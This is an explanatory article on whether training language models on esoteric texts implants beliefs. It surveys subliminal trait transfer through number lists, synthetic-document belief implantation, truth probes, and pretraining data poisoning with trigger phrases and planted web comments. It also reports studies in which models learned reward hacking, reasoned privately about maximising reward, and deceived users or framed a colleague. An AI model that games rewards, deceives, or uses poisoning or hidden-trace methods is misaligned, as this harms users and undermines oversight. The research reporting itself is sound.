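The student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model. The trained model's figure fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the standard system prompt that had accompanied the numbers in training. The effect did not appear for some animals and some models.

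The trait can also be a habit, such as answering in German. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write number lists. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists, all written for a user named Michael, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy of the model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time, even though no training answer contained a German word.

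Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student copy trained on those answers became better at counting letters. In the most successful version, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8 percent.

Subliminal learning also makes the experiment with 666 and 1488 harder to interpret, because the researchers got those sequences from a model they had told to give evil answers. The numbers' bad reputations may have caused the harmful replies, but the lists could also have carried a hidden trace of that model.

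### Why a shared starting point matters

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect by comparing a model's activations under two prompts:

cat direction = average activations with "You love cats" − average activations with a neutral prompt

Pushing the model's activations in this direction makes it favour cats and, because of accidental connections in that particular network, slightly changes which numbers it writes. When a copy of the model trains on those numbers, each update includes a small but consistent push in the same direction. The copy has the same accidental connections, so the push that helps it predict the numbers also makes it favour cats.

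Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the direction from the teacher's activations while keeping its prompt about cats. The resulting lists passed on almost none of the preference. When they instead added the direction to the activations of a teacher with no cat prompt, its lists did pass on the preference.

A different model has different accidental connections, so the same numbers may not push it towards cats. Blank and colleagues found that directions taken from OLMo made it worse at predicting lists that Qwen wrote when given the same trait. The letter-counting skill did not transfer to a different base model either. In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron student scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent after training on an ordinary teacher's answers.

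The requirement has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests with small models. They counted how often a student preferred an animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students had all trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
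|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A preference can pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly than between related ones. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models needed long training that damaged the student's general use of language.

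Tang and colleagues traced part of the signal to how often the biased teacher began an answer with each number. They replaced every number in the lists with a random one drawn at those frequencies. The new lists still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, so more of the signal in OLMo probably lay in how the numbers followed each other.

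Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues both saw it disappear when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model. The dispute matters little in practice to most hobbyists, because they use LoRA.

### What a sigil could do

In these experiments, signs affected a model through their structure, through associations the model already had, or through statistical traces of a model that wrote them. None of the experiments showed a sign having an effect in any other way, such as through its maker's intention.

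A person who draws a sigil for courage does not share the accidental connections in the model's network, so there is no reason for the shape, or a string of characters that stands for it, to push the model in its own direction for courage. The weak transfer between different models does not change this, because the teachers were all language models.

Signs made by people can still have an effect if they appeared in the model's pretraining text. There, ♄ often appears near the word "Saturn" and 666 near mentions of the devil, so training on either could bring out those associations. A private glyph has no such associations, but if its maker adds a key explaining that it means courage, the model can learn that as it would any other definition. Without a key or a consistent pattern, a page of such glyphs is closer to Hu and colleagues' random strings.

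Training on invented signs can have a different effect if a chatbot writes them. Suppose someone tells a Qwen model to play a magus, has it produce thousands of meaningless strings, and trains another copy of the same model on them. The copy might start to talk like a magus even though no string contains a readable word. Subliminal learning would explain the change, which people could mistake for proof that the signs have power.

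Text by human writers can carry a similar trace if a model selects it. Blank and colleagues cite a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that picks a subset of existing training data to give a model a bias that the full data did not contain. The method selects texts using a model's scores, so the pattern comes from the selection and not from the writers. An occult anthology compiled by a chatbot could in principle have the same problem, even if every passage is centuries old.

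Researchers can sometimes see such a trace after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a model's activations before and after training on number lists gave it a preference for cats. Even on unrelated web text, the difference was associated with words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

As a simpler check, a hobbyist could train a second copy of Qwen on strings in the same format, generated by a Qwen model with no magus prompt. If only the magus's strings change how the copy talks, the hobbyist could then train an unrelated model on them. A change that appears in Qwen but not in the unrelated model probably comes from a trace that the model generating the strings left in them, and hand-drawn signs would not reproduce it.

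## Testing whether the model believes what it was taught

Training two copies of a model that differ in only one respect can show whether a set of strings carries a hidden trace. A test for belief needs the same kind of comparison, along with several kinds of question, because a model can agree with a doctrine when asked about it and ignore it everywhere else. The example below is a version of the doctrine that Saturn governs lead, with the practical consequence that sheet lead cast on a Saturday lasts longer.

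### The test in order

1. Write the questions and the scoring rules, then record the original model's answers before any training. Fifty different questions are better than five questions asked ten times, because repeated answers to one question tend to be alike.
2. Train a control copy on the same amount of ordinary text, in the same style and with the same settings. If the doctrine comes in imitation Renaissance treatises, the control could learn from imitation Renaissance treatises on bookbinding and drainage.
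3. Ask all three models about the doctrine directly, then about its consequences, and then give them tasks that never mention it.
4. Challenge the answers that agree with the doctrine. Challenge some true answers too, to see how easily the model backs down in general.
5. Score frame and stance separately, with the answers shuffled so that the scorer doesn't know which model wrote them.
6. Check unrelated subjects, such as health, money and whether some invented books exist.

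| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | Does the day of casting affect how long lead sheet lasts? |
| Consequence | Two identical lead roofs went up in the same month and one failed early. What might explain it? |
| Task | Write a weekly production schedule for a foundry that casts lead, tin and copper. |
| Challenge | A laboratory compared sheet cast on every day of the week and found no difference. Is your answer still right? |
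| Unrelated | I have had a cough for two months. Should I see a doctor? |

All of these are in plain modern English, because a question written in the style of a grimoire would encourage an answer in the same style.

A second control, training on documents that deny the claim, is worth the extra effort. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on two sets of documents that used the relevant keywords about equally often. One set described an AI that games its tests and the other an AI that never does. For the foundry, the opposing set would discuss Saturn, Saturdays and lead just as often but deny any connection. A change that appears after both kinds of training comes from the subject or the vocabulary, and a change that appears after only one probably comes from the claim.

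Testers need to decide in advance how to count unclear answers. Slocum and colleagues discarded them, while Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, kept them in the total. Suppose 31 answers out of 50 agree with the doctrine, 9 disagree and 10 are unclear. The belief rate is 62 percent if the unclear answers are kept in the total and 78 percent if they are discarded. The choice matters more when the training text is old-fashioned prose, because De Bernardis found that training on it produced more completions with no clear position.

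Answers that mention neither version of a claim raise a related problem. Slocum and colleagues counted these answers as belief in the true version when they asked about the claim's consequences, and as unclear when they asked for rough estimates. Both rules are defensible, but the resulting percentages are not comparable.

The challenge should also be an argument rather than an official-looking document. In one test, Slocum and colleagues inserted an invented web search result that described the true version of events in detail, and belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But when the search result supported the false version, the original model accepted it about as readily, even though it had learned the true one. When a model changes its answer to match a document, this therefore shows mainly that models tend to accept what is in their context.

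### A rise from 4 to 31

Suppose that the original model agrees with the doctrine in 4 of 50 answers, and that the trained model agrees in 31. Another 50 questions would have given slightly different numbers, so each result needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small counts:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that agree, *n* is the number of answers, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

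| Model | Answers that agree | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 50 | 8% | 3–19% |
| Trained on the doctrine | 31 of 50 | 62% | 48–74% |

The intervals are far apart, so chance is a very poor explanation for the rise. But the rise alone is not enough to conclude that the model now believes in planetary metals.

Then the control comes back. After training on treatises about bookbinding and drainage, it agrees with the doctrine in 24 of 50 answers, or 48 percent, with an interval of 35 to 61 percent. The useful comparison is now between the two trained models:

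difference = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

This gives a difference of 0.14 ± 0.19, a range from 5 points lower to 33 points higher. The control, which never saw the doctrine, accounts for 20 of the 27 extra answers. Perhaps both models have adopted an antique style, and text in that style tends to treat planets as ruling metals. The experiment has shown that the style changes the answers, but not that the doctrine has any further effect.

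The test also hasn't shown that the doctrine adds nothing. If the shares stayed at 62 and 48 percent, about 100 questions per model would be just enough for the confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero. The tester would need nearly 200 per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Comparing the answers question by question can also help, since both models received the same 50. If the doctrine model agreed on all 24 of the control's questions and on seven more, the models would differ on only those seven, all in the same direction. Chance would produce a split that one-sided only once in 64 tries. If instead the doctrine model alone agreed on 12 questions and the control alone agreed on 5, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

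These calculations don't account for differences between training runs. Training on the same documents in a different random order can produce a somewhat different model, so it is better to train several copies of each model if the budget allows.

### Three ways to implant a claim

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough belief tests so far, comparing three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false claim. The first was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts that Claude wrote for each claim. The second was direct weight editing, which finds a matrix that seems to hold a fact and alters it so that the model gives a different answer about the same subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for baking cakes. The third was training on synthetic documents.

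They used 24 claims in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Recent event, within the model's training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ended | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

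To measure generality, they gave the models practical tasks, asked about consequences and requested rough estimates. For example, a model taught the false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven. Models taught through prompting or synthetic documents used the claims in these tests, though less reliably in practical tasks when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. The false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Direct weight editing mostly failed, often implanting one detail of a story and leaving the rest unchanged.

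The prompted model and the model trained on documents responded differently when the researchers challenged them. In one challenge, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model corrected itself and reported the real result, that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, "according to verified information". It also maintained this claim through a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

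Describing situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm helped to separate pretence from belief. When the researchers told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, it often dropped the claim in these situations. Models trained on documents kept it much more often, at least for recent events and subtle falsehoods. For the foundry, an equivalent test would be a question about a hospital's radiation shielding, where a bad casting could injure someone.

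Extra reasoning made little difference. A Qwen model trained in the same way still held its implanted beliefs when it was told to question its own knowledge and allowed up to about 1,200 tokens of thinking before it answered. It reversed its position partway through in 10 percent of cases or fewer. Asking a model trained on occult texts to "think carefully" is therefore a weak test of whether it believes them.

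Asking the questions in another language may be a better test. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. A style learned from English esoteric texts should be harder to carry into Korean than a claim about lead. If the model stops agreeing with the doctrine in other languages, style was probably responsible for much of its agreement in English.

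### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Belief in the nine claims in the least plausible class was brittle. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a passage that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues showed models full accounts of the true and false versions side by side, neither prompting nor training on documents led them to choose the false account very often.

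If the doctrine that Saturn affects lead is meant physically, it belongs with these claims, because metallurgy already explains how lead behaves without reference to Saturn. A hobbyist can therefore expect a model that sounds convinced in conversation but calls the doctrine false when asked to check a passage for errors. A test will reveal this inconsistency only if it includes both kinds of question.

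A model's belief in some esoteric claims could be more robust. Slocum and colleagues classed their theory of Fibonacci ratios in financial markets as subtle because it attributed the pattern to traders' habits. A set of documents could likewise claim that lead made on Saturdays is better because foundries are quieter at weekends and the workers take more care. A model might well come to believe and defend that claim, but it would be a claim about staffing and no longer about astrology.

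Other doctrines are too vague to contradict anything. "Saturn is the soul of lead" makes no testable prediction, so a model has little reason to reject it and no clear way to apply it. The model could score very well on direct questions about the doctrine without it having any effect on the production schedule.

### What a probe can detect

Behaviour can't always separate a model that holds a belief from one that has learned to act as if it did. Slocum and colleagues therefore also examined the models' activations with truth probes. A probe is linear if it only adds up the activations, each multiplied by a fixed number. In the simplest version, the researcher collects activations for statements known to be true and statements known to be false, and computes

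truth direction = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

A new statement scores high if its activations point along this direction and low if they point the other way. A function usually then maps the score to a number between 0 and 1, so that it looks like a probability.

Slocum and colleagues used a related method, logistic regression, to fit their probe to 200 true and false statements about which category something belonged to, such as whether a named airline was a company or an artist. They then tested it on the implanted claims. Whether the model had been prompted or trained on documents, the probe mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, again with the exception of the nine least plausible claims.

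The researchers then built a stricter probe. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that taught 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects that the documents had never covered. The probe was trained to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested on the remaining one. Because the documents also taught true claims, the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic text and had to find a single direction that separated true from false on every subject. Slocum and colleagues explain that frequent mistakes by such a probe would suggest that the model genuinely believes the false claims. The probe caught most of the false claims, but it missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

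| | Prompt | Direct weight editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the claim in related work | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Claim survives challenges | Often not | Rarely | Usually, unless it contradicts basic knowledge |
| Ordinary probe classifies the claim as true | Usually | Rarely | Usually, unless it contradicts basic knowledge |
| Stricter probe classifies the claim as true | No | No | Only the most plausible claims |

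A model may still believe a taught claim that the stricter probe flags. When the researchers broke the probe's direction into more interpretable parts, one part responded to how normal or surprising something sounded. The synthetic documents contained far more words like "surprising" than ordinary web text, so the probe may have been responding to their tone. A probe for a model trained on occult texts could similarly respond to archaic prose. To guard against that, its examples should include true statements in an archaic style and false ones in modern English.

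Another part of the direction responded to conspiracy theories and other popular but unsupported ideas, and counted as evidence that a statement was false. Astrology is one of these ideas and has centuries of commentary, so it may be harder to disguise as ordinary knowledge than a falsehood nobody has heard of.

### Whether neighbouring beliefs move

A person who became convinced that Saturn affects lead would probably change other opinions too, such as whether foundries should keep an astronomical calendar. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to look for such changes in two Llama 3 models, with three and eight billion weights. The false claims concerned cake baking, a new dwarf planet and arithmetic that gives different results in different places. For each claim, the paper used 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated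 statements.

The numbers are average probe scores before and after training, where 1 means "true":

| Claim | Statements | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | The claim itself | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| | Related | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| | Negations | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | The claim itself | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| | Related | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
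| | Negations | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Variable arithmetic | The claim itself | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 |
| | Related | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.60 |
| | Negations | 0.59 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the smaller model, related statements rose with all three claims, but some unrelated statements moved too. In the larger model, unrelated statements were steadier, and related statements clearly rose only with the arithmetic claim. The cake claim rose by 0.38, but the statements that should have followed from it barely moved, so a model can apparently adopt a doctrine as an isolated fact.

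A high score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned something, since the smaller model scored 0.94 on the invented dwarf planet before any training. The study also found that extreme scores moved the most, with low ones rising and high ones falling. Its author concludes that confident beliefs are not stable. Noisy measurements also tend to drift towards the middle, but the unrelated statements showed no such trend, which suggests that noise is not the whole explanation.

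Training on false claims also reduced the gap between the average scores for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods. In the larger model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on conversations about booking flights left it unchanged, but training on correct mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar material can have much the same effect as falsehood. If the gap fell in a model trained on occult texts, that would not show whether the cause was falsehood or unfamiliarity.

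A hobbyist without a probe can run a rougher test with 20 statements that would follow from the doctrine, their 20 negations and 20 unrelated statements. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false" for each statement before and after training.

### Reading the subject from the activations

Someone with access to a model from before and after training can often discover what the training texts were about without reading them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 models with narrow training, most of them trained on false claims, and includes the one that picked up a preference for cats from number lists. The researchers measured how each model's activations on ordinary web text differed before and after training, and translated that difference into words. They also amplified the difference and added it to the trained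 model's activations, which made the model write text that resembled its training documents.

They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. With five questions to the models, the agent found the general subject for 91 percent of the models. Agents that could only talk to the models found it for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

This would be a good way to check whether somebody trained a model on alchemy, but not whether the model believes in it, since a trace shows only what the texts had in common. When the researchers mixed the training documents with an equal amount of web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject from the trace, although most of the belief survived in some models. Slocum and colleagues used the same proportion in their own training and still implanted strong beliefs.

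A simpler check needs no access to the activations. Slocum and colleagues asked their trained models whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, and the models often named the implanted claim. This was probably partly because the training documents had described the claim as surprising.

### From assertion to conduct

A model can pass all the tests described so far and still behave much as it did before. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested behavior directly, using training documents that discussed reward hacking (getting a high score by violating the intent of a task) but contained no examples of a model doing it. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on documents about an AI that games its tests, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the opposing documents.

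So training on descriptions of behaviour can modestly change a model's behaviour. But private reasoning about how to maximise reward became more common with both sets of documents. It rose from 0.5 percent of responses to 7.3 percent with the first set and to 2.2 percent with the second, which discussed reward in order to reject cheating. Similarly, an occult model that often mentions Saturn in its written reasoning may have learned either that Saturn matters or that it doesn't. In the study, further training of the kind companies use to make assistants removed most of the effects.

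*Shallow Beliefs* applies a harder test by checking whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. Learning to cheat on programming tasks can cause emergent misalignment, apparently because models associate cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to break this association in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in tests. Afterwards, the model expressed this view when questioned directly, in practical tasks and in debates, and it rated examples of cheating more favourably than the original model did.

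Then they rewarded it for cheating on 103 programming problems, and its conduct got worse anyway. Jose and Stastny averaged several measures of misconduct, such as deceiving users and framing a colleague. (The figures here leave out one test, on which the model's score had already jumped before it learned to cheat.)

| Model | Before learning to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 |
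| Trained on documents in favour of reward hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The increase was about four times as large in the model that had supposedly learned that cheating was fine. Briefly telling the model during the reward stage that cheating was acceptable in this case worked much better than the 56,000 documents.

Jose and Stastny suggest that training on documents can add a new association but can't easily override an old one. To support this, they trained another copy of Llama on documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Llama had not strongly associated the two before. After this copy learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often.

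The failure may have another cause. The sample document in the paper praises AI systems that find a loophole and report it, and contrasts them with systems that exploit one silently. The programming tasks rewarded silent exploitation, so a model that took such documents seriously could have concluded that its own conduct was bad. However, the trained model approved of the actual cheating when shown it. The experiment can't settle the question, because it used one base model and only four or five runs of each kind.

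Other work supports the idea that documents can guide later learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different written accounts of how a developer's model should behave, then gave the models identical further training. The models ended up with different values depending on which account their documents had described.

The evidence on good conduct is mixed too. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on documents about the company's constitution for Claude and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved conduct in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Training on cases close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a related experiment with fictional scenarios. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, scores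 rose in settings close to the documents, but not in more realistic ones, and the gains often disappeared after further post-training.

This may be because Anthropic's documents reinforced a character the model already had, while Jose and Stastny's contradicted something it had learned. Esoteric doctrines also vary in whether they contradict what a model has learned. A model would learn a private system about unfamiliar things as a new association, but to believe that planets influence metals, it would have to replace associations it already has.

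An adaptation of *Shallow Beliefs* could test whether a model applies a doctrine to new cases. A tester could invent a system that assigns lead to a made-up star and its day, Tuesday, and tin to another star and Friday, then train a model on documents about it. A second, very short round of training would show a foundry casting lead on Tuesdays, with no reason given and no mention of stars. The tester would then ask when the same foundry should cast tin. If the model picks Friday much more often than a control that had only the second round, it has used the doctrine to interpret new information. A model that picks days at random may still be able to recite the whole system perfectly.

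## How far a user can influence a model that a company trains

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so a user who explains an esoteric doctrine to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini does not change the model that other people are using. But the company may later put the conversation into the training data for a new model, and text on the public web can end up there too.

### Which chats the companies may use

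OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to train on ordinary consumer chats, and all let users refuse. The main rules are in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that controls training | Improve the model for everyone | Model Improvement | Keep activity |
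| Chats left out even when the setting is on | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
| What the company may still use when it is off | Chats the user rates, and sessions in some security programmes | Chats the user rates, and chats flagged for safety review | Feedback, along with the last 24 hours of chats |

These rules cover personal accounts. OpenAI does not train on business accounts by default, and Anthropic has separate terms for commercial customers.

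ChatGPT's setting is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented its setting as a choice users make at sign-up. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic may now use chats unless the user turns the setting off. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, describes the version in force from July 2026 in the same way. Google's setting was on by default for adults in March 2025.

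A user who has turned off training but gives a thumbs-up to an answer about Saturn may still let OpenAI train on the entire conversation. OpenAI may also train on uploaded files and images, depending on the user's settings. Anthropic does not train on the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, but this exclusion does not cover text that the user copies into the chat, such as a pasted grimoire.

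The settings mostly apply to future conversations. Opting out at OpenAI covers only new conversations. Anthropic's setting covers new and resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation can bring it into the training data. Anthropic leaves deleted conversations out of future training. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

### What a company might learn from a chat

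The companies may train on these chats, but they do not promise to use any particular one. Their policies give no timetable and no figure for the share of chats used in training. Before a chat could affect anyone else's answers, the company would have to select it, train a model on it and release that model. If a stranger's chatbot mentions a private doctrine a few days after the doctrine's inventor explained it to ChatGPT, training is a very unlikely cause.

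Even if a chat is used in training, the model may not learn the doctrine. Google's reviewers assess whether answers are inaccurate, harmful or low-quality and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If a user persuades Gemini that foundries should cast lead on Saturdays and a reviewer reads the chat, the reviewer would probably correct the answer. Training on that correction would push the model away from the doctrine.

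The user's messages may also have little effect on the model. If the company trains only on the assistant's replies, as is usual, the model doesn't learn to produce the user's long explanation of planetary metals.

A company can accidentally spread a habit through its models, as OpenAI did with mentioning goblins. That habit came from the company's own training rewards and its reuse of model answers in training, neither of which a single user controls.

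### A year of writing in 15 trillion tokens

Suppose somebody writes 2,000 words a day about Saturn for a year. That comes to about 730,000 words, or roughly a million tokens. Suppose also that a company includes all of it in a pretraining collection of 15 trillion tokens, a realistic size for a large model. The share is

1,000,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000067

or about 0.000007 percent. If religion and spirituality make up 4.8 percent of the collection, as Wettig and colleagues found for one set of web text, they account for 720 billion tokens. Other religious and spiritual writing would then outnumber this person's by 720,000 to one.

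Companies may be more likely to use chats in post-training than in pretraining. Post-training involves far less text, so each chat would make up a larger share of it. But companies also choose that text more carefully, and they are unlikely to select a year of one person's chats about astrology.

### Why 250 documents were enough for a trigger

Even a tiny share of the training data can affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied data poisoning, which means placing text in someone else's training data to change the resulting model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random words. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared in its input, then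 produce gibberish.

A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked in models of every size. This held even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, less than half of what the imaginary astrologer writes in a year. They made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion.

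The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen rather than on their share of the training data. In fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

A likely reason is that the clean text doesn't counteract the poisoned text. If the trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, the model can't learn what should normally follow it from ordinary documents, however many there are. The model only needs enough training steps on the poisoned documents to learn the response. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of these steps matters, because each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same step.

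The claim that Saturn influences lead is different because much of the clean text gives a competing account of lead. Each additional metallurgy handbook or encyclopaedia makes the model more likely to predict the ordinary account. In Churina and colleagues' experiment with conflicting passages, the share of wrong passages affected the results.

Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to implant a false claim, even though they concentrated them all in a short final stage of training. Nobody seems to have measured how many it would take in pretraining, where the documents would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The result for 250 documents can't be used to estimate that number, because producing gibberish after a phrase is much simpler than holding a belief that other text contradicts.

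Even for triggers, the result has limits. The largest training set in the experiments had 260 billion tokens, and a collection of 15 trillion would be about 58 times larger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the triggered switch to German, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive realistic post-training. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

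An invented doctrine may be closer to the trigger case than a famous doctrine is. If somebody makes up an angel, Quessaphel, and a few hundred web pages describe it, no other text disagrees with them. A later model might learn from those pages that Quessaphel rules the metal lead, the way it learns facts about characters in an obscure novel. It would still have trained on plenty of text suggesting that angels do not affect metals.

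General damage to a model also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The results roughly followed

increase in perplexity ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

where the increase is relative to a model trained on clean text, ε is the corrupted share, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. They changed with the size of the model and the length of training. With an invented value of 1.5 for *a*, reducing the corrupted share to a tenth would reduce the damage to about a thirtieth. By this rule, a few incoherent prophecies in a company's data would have no noticeable effect on the quality of its model's writing.

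### Comments on public web pages

An enthusiast may write about a doctrine on websites as well as in chats. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comments would reach a pretraining collection. They replaced existing comments with their own text in saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining, so they posted nothing on real websites. Then they processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training collection.

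Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 percent had comments. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the filters. At these rates, about 0.13 percent of all pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) have comments that survive both steps. For pages that have comments, the chance is about 4 percent.

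That is more than it sounds, since Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. But getting 250 documents into the final collection would still mean trying between 100,000 and a million pages. That is the scale of an organised propaganda campaign, far more than one person discussing alchemy in blog comments would reach. The estimate is based on one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Some websites probably also have protections that don't show up in a saved page.

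Graf and colleagues then tested whether such text affects a model. They trained small models on web text with a trace of added material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. For each of 20 new questions per pair, they compared the probability of an answer praising the favoured company with that of the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company:

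| Added text, as a share of training tokens | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The added text clearly changed the pretrained model. Training the model to follow instructions then removed most of the effect, although nothing in that stage was meant to do so. Smaller models kept more of the preference. With the largest dose of the text, the smallest model still preferred the favoured company 63.9 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 56.5 percent without it.

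These are preferences between brands, and the rest of the training text has no settled answer for the added material to contradict. Nobody challenged the models or gave them a task that depended on the preference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether comments could make a model believe in planetary metals. The fading after post-training also suggests that even a successful change might not reach users.

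It also doesn't show whether the added text's share of the training data or its total amount matters more for this kind of effect. At the lowest dose, the preference rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 points in the largest. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much of the added text, because its training set was 20 times as big. Either the model's size or the larger amount of added text could explain the stronger effect. The lowest dose was also about 150 times a million tokens' share of a 15-trillion-token collection.

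### How a web page can change an answer within a day

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the application adds text from the pages it finds to the model's context. A new page can therefore affect answers to anyone who asks about its subject, without any training. This is the fastest way for an outsider to change what a company's chatbot tells other people, and people can easily mistake it for a change in the model.

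Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested this in early 2026 by publishing an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. The article ranked journalists by their results in a South Dakota contest that never took place. ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claims as fact. Germain described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

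Readers discussed the hoax under Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. The title could lead readers into a common confusion, because the hoax article did not need to enter any training data to have this effect. On February 25, one reader posted an answer from the chatbot Grok. It still named Germain as the champion, but also explained that the article was deliberately fake and that major AI models had picked it up within about 24 hours. By then, Grok could probably find articles about the hoax.

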